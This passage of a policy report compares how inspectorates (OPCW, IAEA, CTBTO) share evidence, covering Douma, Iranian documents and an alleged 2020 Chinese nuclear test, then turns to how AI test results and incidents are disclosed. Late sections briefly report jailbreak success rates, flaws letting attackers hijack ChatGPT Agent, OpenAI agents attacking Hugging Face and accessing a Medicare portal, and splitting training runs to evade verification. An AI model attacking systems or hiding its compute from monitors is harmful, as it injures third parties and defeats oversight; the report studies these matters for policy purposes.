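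The team also examined the claim that someone had carried the cylinders into the buildings. A central argument for staging was that the hole in one roof was too small for the cylinder. The team's experts measured the cylinder and its metal cradle together and concluded that they would have fitted through. They also found that the cylinder could have bounced from the floor onto the bed. The team looked for photographs, intercepted messages and other evidence of staging, but found nothing reliable.

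To time the attack, the team combined observations of aircraft with 14 witness statements. Five helicopters took off from Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:40. The flight to Douma took 8 to 15 minutes, and observers saw five helicopters of the same type over the town between 19:10 and 19:38, when witnesses said the attack happened.

The report also discloses weaker evidence. Two sources said that Syrian officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening, which would have been damning, but the team could not corroborate the story well enough and did not rely on it. The team also set aside an alleged radio transcript because the time did not fit. Satellite images did not confirm that there were chemical weapons at the base.

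The team's attribution of the helicopters to Syria was one of its weaker inferences. Russia flew the same type during the offensive, and the team relied partly on earlier Syrian chlorine attacks and on the absence of conclusive evidence that anyone else had flown these helicopters. Russian flight records could have strengthened or weakened that conclusion.

The team normally gave material from outside sources the OPCW's highest classification and let its own staff see it only when necessary. It moved certain paragraphs from the public version to an annex available to all member states. These restrictions protected witnesses who might have been in danger, but they also prevented the public from checking all the evidence the team had used.

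Arias presented the findings to the Security Council in February 2023, as Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* (2023) reported. Syria and Russia rejected them. Syria had refused to engage with the team throughout its work and had not let it visit the sites. Russia had told the OPCW in February 2022, almost a year before the report, that member states had exceeded their powers by creating the team. More data could not have answered that objection, and Russia offered no evidence about the attack.

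The leaks seem to have changed how Russia argued. In May 2019 it accepted that the experts were competent. By March 2020 Shulgin was citing "machinations" over the Douma report in another *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2020). He also demanded reform of the fact-finding mission and an end to investigations without site visits, although the mission had visited Douma. Russia's conclusion about the attack had not changed since April 2018, but Russia now had a better case against the OPCW.

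### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons work

In the chemical cases, the accused government could at least read the full Salisbury report or the restricted paragraphs on Douma, while Iran could not properly examine the documents behind the accusations against it.

From the mid-2000s, several governments gave the IAEA documents that seemed to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not inspect the originals. This seriously limited its ability to contest the documents, because an expert can test an original's paper, ink, stamps or metadata, but a retyped extract preserves little except the words. The governments also had a strong reason to withhold the originals, which might show Iran who had copied them and when.

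Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), an article from the news agency IPS, accused the IAEA of ignoring evidence of fabrication and doing little to test the documents' authenticity. The article is one-sided, but it quotes the agency's reasoning at the time, which was that the material was credible because it was detailed, generally consistent, and seemed to come from several sources over different periods.

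The agency disclosed much more in November 2011, when it set out what it believed Iran had done in a 14-page annex to a report (IAEA, 2011). According to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011), the evidence included material from ten member states and from a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme. The evidence was stronger for the period before 2003 than for later years, and it did not show that Iran had built a weapon. Iran dismissed the report.

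Russia objected to the report's publication, judging by a Reuters headline listed in FAS's *IAEA Releases New Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2011). That objection is awkward for its later demands for openness. Russia may have feared that publication would harden positions and disrupt diplomacy, which is a respectable reason. But together with the Salisbury case, the objection suggests that a government's view of transparency depends a good deal on whom the evidence would hurt.

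In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) again explained how it had corroborated its information. It said the information came from many independent sources, including its own work, member states and Iran itself, and that these sources agreed on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates. The agency also compared the information with what it already knew about Iran's nuclear programme.

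Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a weapons programme existed, and then sees ten reports, each twice as likely to appear if the programme existed as if it did not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to over 99 per cent. If all ten repeat one original document, it rises to only 18 per cent. Agreement on names and dates also does not rule out forgery, because a competent forger would make sure they matched.

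International Policy Digest's *IAEA Credibility and its Latest Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program* objects that the agency relied on a handful of states with similar political aims, and that governments which appeared to confirm each other's claims might have been sharing the same intelligence. Citing ten member states does not answer this objection, because friendly intelligence agencies exchange material.

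Iran's own information and the agency's own findings are better corroboration. A foreign forger could not control what Iranian officials told the agency. Outsiders would want to know how much of the case would hold up without the supplied documents. The agency could tell them without identifying any spy, for example by saying which conclusions depended on supplied material alone.

### Judging a whole state

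A related dispute, over the IAEA's "state-level concept", began around 2012. The agency's inspectors had traditionally concentrated on individual plants, checking declared nuclear material against records. Under the state-level concept, they also evaluate a country as a whole. They plan inspections using everything they know about its nuclear activities, including satellite images, trade data, open publications and information from other governments.

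The agency has good reason for the approach, because Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who concentrated on its declared sites. But Russia and several other countries worried that the agency would treat similar states differently, and that intelligence from a rival might determine which states received more scrutiny. A state can contest an inspector's count of fuel rods much more easily than an overall judgement based partly on secret reports.

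The secretariat explained its approach to the IAEA's board in a 2013 report and a longer 2014 supplement. It described how it evaluated information and gave assurances that states' legal obligations would not change. The board took note of the supplement in September 2014, and the argument became less heated, although Russia kept some reservations.

This dispute gives advocates of openness more encouragement than the others. The secretariat explained its method without releasing anybody's intelligence, and some of the resistance faded. But it also promised to limit what it would do, and governments may have been responding to that promise rather than the explanation. It also helped that nobody was accusing a particular country of cheating.

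### Why inspectorates accept intelligence

Acton argues that an inspectorate needs intelligence from national agencies, despite the suspicion it causes, and that the agencies also need inspectors. The agencies are flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret activity, but no government will let a rival's spies search its factories. International inspectors can get in because states regard them as legitimate, and once inside they can confirm or disprove an allegation.

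Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, and that it seems to have become more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He wants it to become still more common and less controversial. But an inspectorate's legitimacy rests partly on its independence from the governments supplying the leads. If it seems to repeat their accusations, it may lose the access that made it useful to those governments.

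His division of labour works best when intelligence leads inspectors to something they can observe for themselves, as in the earlier example of a tip about an undeclared Chinese cluster. Iran was harder because much of the alleged work was research that had ended years earlier, and a finished calculation may leave nothing to inspect, so the documents had to serve as evidence as well as leads. An AI secretariat would have the same problem with a training run that ended before anyone told it about the data centre, especially if the operator had erased the logs.

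### Who can check for themselves

Some states depend on inspectorates less than others because they have satellites, spies and specialised laboratories, and can privately test a finding before they respond to it. In April 2018 Lavrov boasted that Russia had "abilities to receive confidential information", as quoted in Intel Today's *Salisbury Incident* (2018).

Most governments could neither obtain the Spiez results nor test Lavrov's claim about them. Every party to the convention was entitled to the same full report, but a country without a chemical weapons laboratory could do little with the nerve agent structure it contained. When Üzümcü explained the control sample, such a country had to believe him, believe Lavrov, or follow an ally that claimed to have better information.

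Similarly, in the Douma case, Russia was well placed to check the OPCW's account of the helicopters because it flew aircraft in the area and operated closely with the Syrian air force. The United States had its own information. Henderson said that three American officials had briefed the fact-finding team in July 2018, and Syria asked the OPCW to confirm this. The OPCW neither confirmed nor denied it, but replied that its Executive Council had invited all states to provide relevant information. States with intelligence services are much better able to make use of that invitation.

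This inequality lets a powerful state catch a mistaken or biased inspectorate when nobody else could. It also lets the state use its reputation for secret knowledge to spread doubt, because others can't tell whether it has found a flaw or invented one. Russia published no flight data that might have refuted the OPCW, and it suffered little for not doing so.

The hypothetical AI agreement would have the same imbalance. The United States and China could check a finding against satellite images, chip sales and intercepted messages. A country that hosted some of the chips might have only the secretariat's report and the two governments' opposing interpretations of it.

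### Would more openness have persuaded anyone?

The critics had good reason to complain about secrecy, and a neutral observer could reasonably have shared their complaints. The OPCW did not provide the engineering reports on which its 2019 finding partly relied, and it investigated the dissenters' conduct without publicly resolving their technical argument. Iran could not test the originals of documents that the IAEA considered credible.

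The accused governments gave little sign that more evidence would have satisfied them. Russia had called Douma a provocation before the OPCW published anything, and it rejected the attribution team's authority before the team reported. Syria asked for data in 2020 while refusing access to the sites. The 2023 report addressed several of their arguments in detail, but neither government withdrew its claims.

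Persuading the accused may be the wrong test. The OPCW also needed to convince undecided governments, the public in its member states and people inclined to trust a dissenting inspector. Statements by the Russian and Syrian governments are no evidence of how many people in these audiences changed their minds after the 2023 report, or would have changed them if the engineering studies had come out in 2019. The calculation of how far people discount a distrusted accuser suggests that these audiences may respond strongly to evidence from someone they trust, even when the accused does not.

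No inspectorate has made a comparable accusation with its raw data open from the beginning, so these cases can't be compared with an open one. They are also famous because somebody disputed them, which makes them a poor guide to how states receive ordinary findings. The leaks were a poor test of openness because they came out in fragments, without most of the opposing evidence, and people who wanted to discredit the finding chose the timing. Publishing the three engineering reports with the experts' names removed would have been a fairer test. Engineers anywhere could have compared them with Henderson's assessment, and their verdict would have been harder to dismiss than the OPCW's own.

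## Shared monitoring data under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Unlike the OPCW and the IAEA, the organisation that monitors the treaty, the CTBTO in Vienna, gives its raw measurements to every government that has signed, including any under suspicion, and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. Few international verification systems have come closer to making raw data open. In 2026, a dispute over an alleged Chinese test gave outsiders a chance to use the data.

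### From the station to the member states

The CTBTO's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 in operation in February. Some measure shaking in the ground, some pick up sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material.

The seismic stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the centre processes the data. Software compares the strength of the signal over a short window with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio is high enough. It then searches for a place and time at which a single event could have caused the detections at several stations. Analysts check the resulting list and publish a reviewed bulletin. About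 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and the analysts find the rest in other ways.

Governments receive the recordings as well as the bulletins, so a country with seismologists can redo the analysis and a country without them can at least read the results. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake to the states. The protocol also has no provision for calculating how powerful an explosion was.

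Governments have access to the CTBTO's data, but the public mostly does not. Researchers can apply for free access to archived data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, under a contract that sets the terms of use. Scientists have used the recordings to study whale migration, and the CTBTO also supplies data for tsunami warnings. Many other seismometers belong to universities and national geological surveys, which often publish what they record.

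### The Kara Sea and Nyonoksa

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a small tremor from the direction of Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. US officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists outside government, who had their own recordings, placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A weaker shock from the same area a few hours later looked like an aftershock. Later that year the CIA accepted that the event had not been a nuclear test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, notes that independent experts recalled the CIA's mistake when the United States accused China of a violation.

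The second case exposed a weakness in the network. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Within days, several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, made the gap public and said the operators had reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO and that sending such data was voluntary. At least two of the stations later resumed sending data and began to send their backlog.

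Nobody thought Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at Nyonoksa, so other governments did not need the data to judge compliance with the ban. But they might have used it to work out what kind of device had exploded. If that was why the stations stopped transmitting, Russia was withholding verification data to keep others from learning something unrelated to compliance. The technical explanation could also be true, though it is hard to believe that several stations failed by coincidence in the same week.

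### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory to the test ban treaty. A 2019 US report had raised only "concerns" about Chinese activity.

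DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs part of the energy, so less reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

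On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details that others could check. Station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at the Lop Nor test grounds in western China. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He said the signal did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast.

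Floyd then issued a second statement, saying that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the system can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test, and nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone".

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd first reported nothing suspicious and then, eleven days later, announced two events. The most likely explanation is that DiNanno had given only a date, whereas Yeaw gave a time, and Floyd's second statement begins with that time. The statements are also compatible, because a network can detect a tremor too small to show the characteristics of an explosion. But a reader of the first statement would reasonably have concluded that the network had detected nothing. Floyd could have avoided the confusion by saying on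 6 February that the network records many small events it cannot identify.

### What one station could show

An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves, which arrive first, and weak shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other and produces much stronger shear waves. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, recalls that most students in her introductory earthquake course could tell the two apart on an exam. Small events are harder to tell apart because their waves may barely rise above the background noise.

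NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the 09:18 signal independently. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But an earthquake sends out stronger shear waves in some directions than in others, and a single station may lie where they are weak. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, stressed that the signal was weak and came from a single station, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR. He thought the evidence could neither establish a test nor rule one out.

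A later earthquake in the same region shows how more data can help identify an event. In February 2022, stations across central Asia and beyond recorded a magnitude 4.8 event close to Lop Nor. Each step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so this event shook the ground roughly a hundred times as hard as the one in 2020. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) compared its waves with those of past earthquakes and past Chinese tests, and found that it resembled the earthquakes more.

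The location of the 2020 events is as uncertain as their cause. Yeaw placed the explosion at the test site, but the coordinates that the CTBTO published are well over 100 kilometres away, according to Osugi. They also put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two shocks 12 seconds apart, but it cannot explain shocks this far apart because the cavity forms where the explosion occurs.

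The coordinates do not rule out an explosion at Lop Nor, though. With one station, seismologists have to estimate the direction the waves came from and the distance they travelled. A five-degree error in direction shifts the estimated position of an event 720 kilometres away by about 63 kilometres. NORSAR cautioned that nobody could determine the position precisely. The coordinates are also consistent with two unrelated earthquakes or a blast at a mine somewhere else.

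### What the wider data could add

Kitov, a seismologist who has published on the data centre's methods for more than a decade, looked for events that the centre's routine processing had missed. His preprint uses recordings from all available CTBTO stations, whereas NORSAR relied on one good station. He searched from 21 to 23 June 2020 because news reports of the original accusation gave no time of day.

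Kitov's method, waveform cross-correlation, slides the recorded waves of a known event along new recordings to look for a match. Nearby events produce similar waves, so the method can find a signal that a detector based only on strength would miss. Kitov estimates that it can detect events about ten times smaller than such a detector can. He selected 76 known events as templates and required matches at several stations to point to the same source.

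The search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov suspects that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the list, so some of the events may not be real. Kitov does not say whether any of them matches the signals at 09:18, and his method would have difficulty detecting a signal that only one station recorded well. The preprint therefore neither supports nor undermines the American claim. Its more useful finding is that the official bulletin is complete in this region only down to about magnitude 4.0. A magnitude 2.75 event produces about one-eighteenth the ground motion of a magnitude 4.0 event, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

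The official bulletin lists only one event for that area and date, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, seem to have found the same earthquake in an American public database, which lists a magnitude 4.1 event at 6:38 pm local time, about 200 kilometres from the test site. Their search of public databases found no event at the site itself and missed the two small events that the CTBTO later announced, so public databases were a poor substitute for the network's own recordings.

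Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also compared commercial satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change around the tunnels in the northern test area. They acknowledge that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in those tunnels without leaving a mark visible from above.

| Who | Main data | Conclusion |
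|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Station PS23, perhaps also secret intelligence | A nuclear explosion |
| CTBTO | Its own network | Two very small events of unknown cause |
| NORSAR | Mainly one station in Kazakhstan | Could be an explosion or an earthquake |
| Kitov | All available CTBTO stations, over three days | 30 possible small events, none identified as a test |
| Rodgers and Bermudez | Satellite images and public earthquake databases | No sign of a test, but no disproof |

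### How much a cavity could hide

NORSAR estimated that an unmuffled explosion with this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Setting off a device in a cavity, known as decoupling, reduces its apparent yield, so in that case the true yield would be NORSAR's estimate multiplied by the reduction factor. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the best recorded decoupling, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock.

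| Apparent yield | True yield in hard rock | True yield in salt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The sources disagree about which column applies to Lop Nor. Rodgers and Bermudez say that its salt lake makes the site suitable for decoupling. Liang says that China conducted its known tests there in granite and other rock. Kitov adds that in hard rock, vaporised material can seep through cracks to the surface and reveal the explosion even if seismometers miss it.

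*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (SWP, 2026), an August analysis from a German foreign-policy institute, finds the evidence inconclusive but concludes that Germany should take the accusation seriously. That position is defensible, but part of the argument for it is circular. SWP takes an American estimate of 10 tons, assumes that China used decoupling, and arrives at 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are less powerful. The large yield comes entirely from the assumption. Without it, a few tons of ordinary explosives could have caused the signal, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Stone, 2026).

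SWP also describes the signals as "two clearly distinguishable explosions" beneath the test site and says they do not match natural earthquakes. Neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR made such strong claims. SWP says national monitoring stations also recorded the event. If those recordings are good, publishing them would help settle where it happened.

### Evidence that would have settled it

Radioactive gas or dust from Lop Nor would be much stronger evidence than a tremor. Osugi notes that, as of March, nobody had announced finding any. The United States has aircraft that collect such samples, and it may also have satellite images or intercepted conversations. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* relays a Washington Post report of 9 March that American intelligence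 agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests. If the report is right, the agencies may have a good case that they cannot reveal without helping China hide its next test, which is the adaptation cost that Carnegie and Carson describe.

China's earthquake agency also runs a large network of seismometers, some presumably much closer to Lop Nor than Kazakhstan is, but keeps most of the data from foreigners. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that Chinese seismologists surely had relevant recordings and suggested encouraging China to share them. Recordings from several sides could locate the event and show whether the shear waves were weak only in some directions. China's reluctance is only weak evidence of guilt, since it closed the network to outsiders long before anyone made this accusation. But if none of the tremors was a test, China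 could clear itself by sharing the old recordings, which would reveal few secrets.

Under the treaty, the two governments would first consult. If doubts remained, the United States could request an on-site inspection, and inspectors could look for an underground cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. Disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and it still prevents anyone from inspecting the site.

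The United States is trying to lower the detection limit. On 30 September, it used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). With better models, someone might also be able to reinterpret the 2020 recording, but they would still have good data from only one station.

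### What sharing the data achieved

Yeaw spoke with great confidence about a single signal. Two days later, NORSAR published its own analysis and explained why it was less sure. NORSAR did not need American permission to publish, and it had no obvious stake in whether the United States resumed testing. In the Douma case, by contrast, engineers outside the OPCW never saw the expert reports they needed to judge the finding.

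The check protected China from a premature verdict but did not clear it. It also made the disagreement more precise, so that a government that knows nothing about seismology can now see that the dispute depends on one station's recording, an uncertain location and an assumed cavity. That government can ask Washington for its other evidence and Beijing for its seismic data. Neither Washington nor Beijing changed its position. Like any re-analysis of the same raw data, the second opinion had limited value, because everyone who relied on PS23 lacked the same information.

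The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network can reliably identify only those above about 500 tonnes. Accusations about smaller explosions will tend to end like this one. The limit is lower in some places. Liang cites a report by two experts at a US weapons laboratory suggesting that recordings of past tests could help to detect new explosions of a few tons at known test sites. But detecting an event is easier than identifying it, and the CTBTO did detect the events of June 2020.

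If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would consider permitting very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, under transparent monitoring. This would bring the legal limit closer to what instruments can verify, but it would allow some of the testing the treaty was meant to stop. The designers of an AI agreement would face a similar choice when setting a compute threshold. A low threshold would cover more of the dangerous training runs but would produce more accusations that nobody could prove or refute.

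### Why AI records are different

A government cannot keep the seismic waves it causes within its borders. China could not have prevented a station in Kazakhstan from recording the tremor, and forging one station's data would not deceive anyone about an explosion large enough for twenty others to record. Seismic recordings also reveal little about a station's surroundings beyond ground motion, so a host country gives up few secrets by sharing them. Russia's behaviour after Nyonoksa suggests that governments share data less readily when it might reveal more.

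A training run produces no signal of this kind that a foreign laboratory could record in detail. Workload records and the traffic between chips exist only inside the data centre, and even Cankaya's network taps miss any traffic routed around them. If the secretariat sent the readable traffic to every party, as the CTBTO does with its recordings, it would give each firm's secrets to its competitors' governments. The recipients would still have only one source to analyse. The Lop Nor dispute resembles AI verification most closely in this respect, because only one station had a good record and everyone depended on it.

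Electricity use is a partial exception. If, as before, a chip achieves 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 97 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 20 gigawatt-hours could have performed at most about a fifth of the run, so outsiders could rule out that site without seeing any code. But a site that used 100 gigawatt-hours might have trained a forbidden model, trained ten permitted ones or spent the year running models for customers, and power data alone would not show which.

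Electricity data can clear a site only under certain conditions. More efficient chips do more work with the same electricity, so a bound on computing based on old hardware would be too low. The most accurate meter belongs to the operator or its utility, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the grid's records. Foreign analysts would therefore have to estimate consumption from external evidence such as cooling equipment and power lines.

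Satellites can find large data centres and follow their construction, and any country that buys commercial images can check another's interpretation of them. The images show much less about what happens indoors. Rodgers and Bermudez could not tell from theirs whether China had tested a nuclear device in a known tunnel, and a data centre looks the same from above whatever its chips are computing. A state that divided a forbidden run among many ordinary sites would hide it from outside observers much as a cavity hides an underground explosion, except that the run would not produce even a weak seismic signal for them to analyse.

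## How AI test results and incident reports are disclosed now

People outside an AI company can learn little about a training run from a distance, so they depend on what the company and its government tell them. National institutes test some models, European officials receive safety documents from developers, and companies report some of their own accidents. The officials involved usually see far more than the public does.

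### Government testing in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. American developers give it access to their models voluntarily, sometimes before release. By May 2026 CAISI had reportedly done about 40 evaluations, but it did not name the models. A developer that receives the results for its own model can dispute them, but other people cannot because they don't know which models CAISI tested or what it found.

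The public can therefore infer nothing from CAISI's silence about a new model. CAISI may have found no problem, found one that the developer fixed, found one that the developer did not fix, or never tested the model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish more about American models. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

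CAISI has also named Chinese models. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it reported that the company's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own computers without asking permission or agreeing to secrecy. Anyone with enough hardware can run similar tests and challenge the result. But the US government also had a reason to publicise a Chinese competitor's weaknesses, so confidentiality may not fully explain the difference in treatment.

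Some secrets need to be kept only briefly. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Together they let an attacker take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, and the public learned of them afterwards. Earlier publication would have helped attackers, but once the flaws were fixed, disclosure did OpenAI little harm beyond some embarrassment.

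The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, and it cannot block a model's release. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It has since published many results under the models' real names. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, while keeping some of the most dangerous test questions secret. Outsiders can therefore see the findings and much of the method, but little of the raw data. They can run Inspect on a released model with public questions, but they cannot check a score that depends on secret questions or on a version of the model that only the institute received.

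### What European officials see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the severe risks those models pose and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
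|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: the developer's rules for managing severe risks | The full text, within five business days of the developer confirming it | A summary, where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks |
| Model report: tests, risks and safeguards for one model | Normally the full text by the time the model goes on the market, unless national security law requires redactions | A summary with high-level results, on the same condition |
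| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing that the code requires |

The model report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can therefore judge from some of the raw data whether the developer has interpreted it fairly. Random selection matters because a developer could otherwise pick the most flattering examples.

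The developer writes the public summary and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office has the full report and can tell whether the developer left out a result to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment, but a reader of the summary cannot.

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what officials may do with such material. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and information that bears on public or national security. They may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission and national authorities may share confidential information with regulators of non-EU countries if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality agreement, but a joint US–China secretariat would not obviously qualify as a regulator of another country.

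Anyone living in the EU can challenge some of this secrecy by asking the Commission for a file under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission may withhold the file to protect commercial interests or an inspection, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The applicant can take a refusal to the EU's General Court. American freedom-of-information law also exempts confidential commercial information, but without weighing the public interest in this way. A successful applicant in Europe would receive only the documents, and might still need access to the model to repeat a test.

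### How quickly incidents become known

Under the European code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment.

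An Australian case shows why that starting point matters. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed without authorisation on 18 June 2026. OpenAI, whose agents were involved, learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The news reached the government between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. The European deadlines did not govern reports to Australia, but a five-day limit like the one for cybersecurity breaches would have brought the news forward by at least five days. Even instant reporting would have saved less than half of the 84 days, because at least 44 had passed before OpenAI was aware of the incident. "Aware" is also imprecise, since an engineer might notice a strange log entry weeks before anyone at the company understands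 that it records a breach.

A law California passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, which will let the public see whether incidents are becoming more common but won't name the companies involved.

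An outside investigation can reveal more about a single incident. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face has its own records of what reached its servers, so it can dispute any account that conflicts with them. But any investigator needs OpenAI's records to establish what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems.

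How much such a report adds to a company's own account depends on who chose the records and who could change the text. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 a year earlier, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. An evaluator under this condition cannot publish a criticism the company refuses to accept, though the findings it does publish may still be true. METR's disclosure at least allowed readers to take the condition into account.

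Exchanges between governments can exclude the public entirely. The planned US–China channel, for example, is for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House's accord with AI companies provides for external auditors, who may see a great deal, but outsiders will benefit only if someone publishes the auditors' conclusions.

### What the Paris call promises

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held talks on the safety of advanced AI with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. The meeting produced a non-binding declaration, the Paris call. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared repository that the public can use.

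The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", name anyone to decide what qualifies or offer a way to appeal. In practice, whoever holds a result will decide whether to publish it. California gives developers similar discretion over the safety documents they must publish, but with conditions that the Paris signatories did not accept. A developer that blacks out a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years.

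A standard format could even make the repository misleading. Suppose two developers each run ten tests, and each gets three alarming results. One publishes everything, while the other classes its three alarming results as sensitive and publishes only the seven good ones. In the repository, the first model appears to have failed 30 per cent of its tests and the second none, although the two did equally well. Readers could spot the problem if developers had to list every test they ran, including those with withheld results, but the declaration does not require this.

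The repository could also hold testing methods, such as benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Publishing them would let outsiders repeat the tests, but it would also let developers train their models on the tests, which would make high scores less meaningful. Evaluators therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some questions even when the answers would be harmless.

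Macron described the commitments more boldly than the declaration does. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* translates his post as promising "better independent, public assessment" of the most advanced models. In the declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that has already agreed with a testing institute to keep results confidential could therefore continue to do so.

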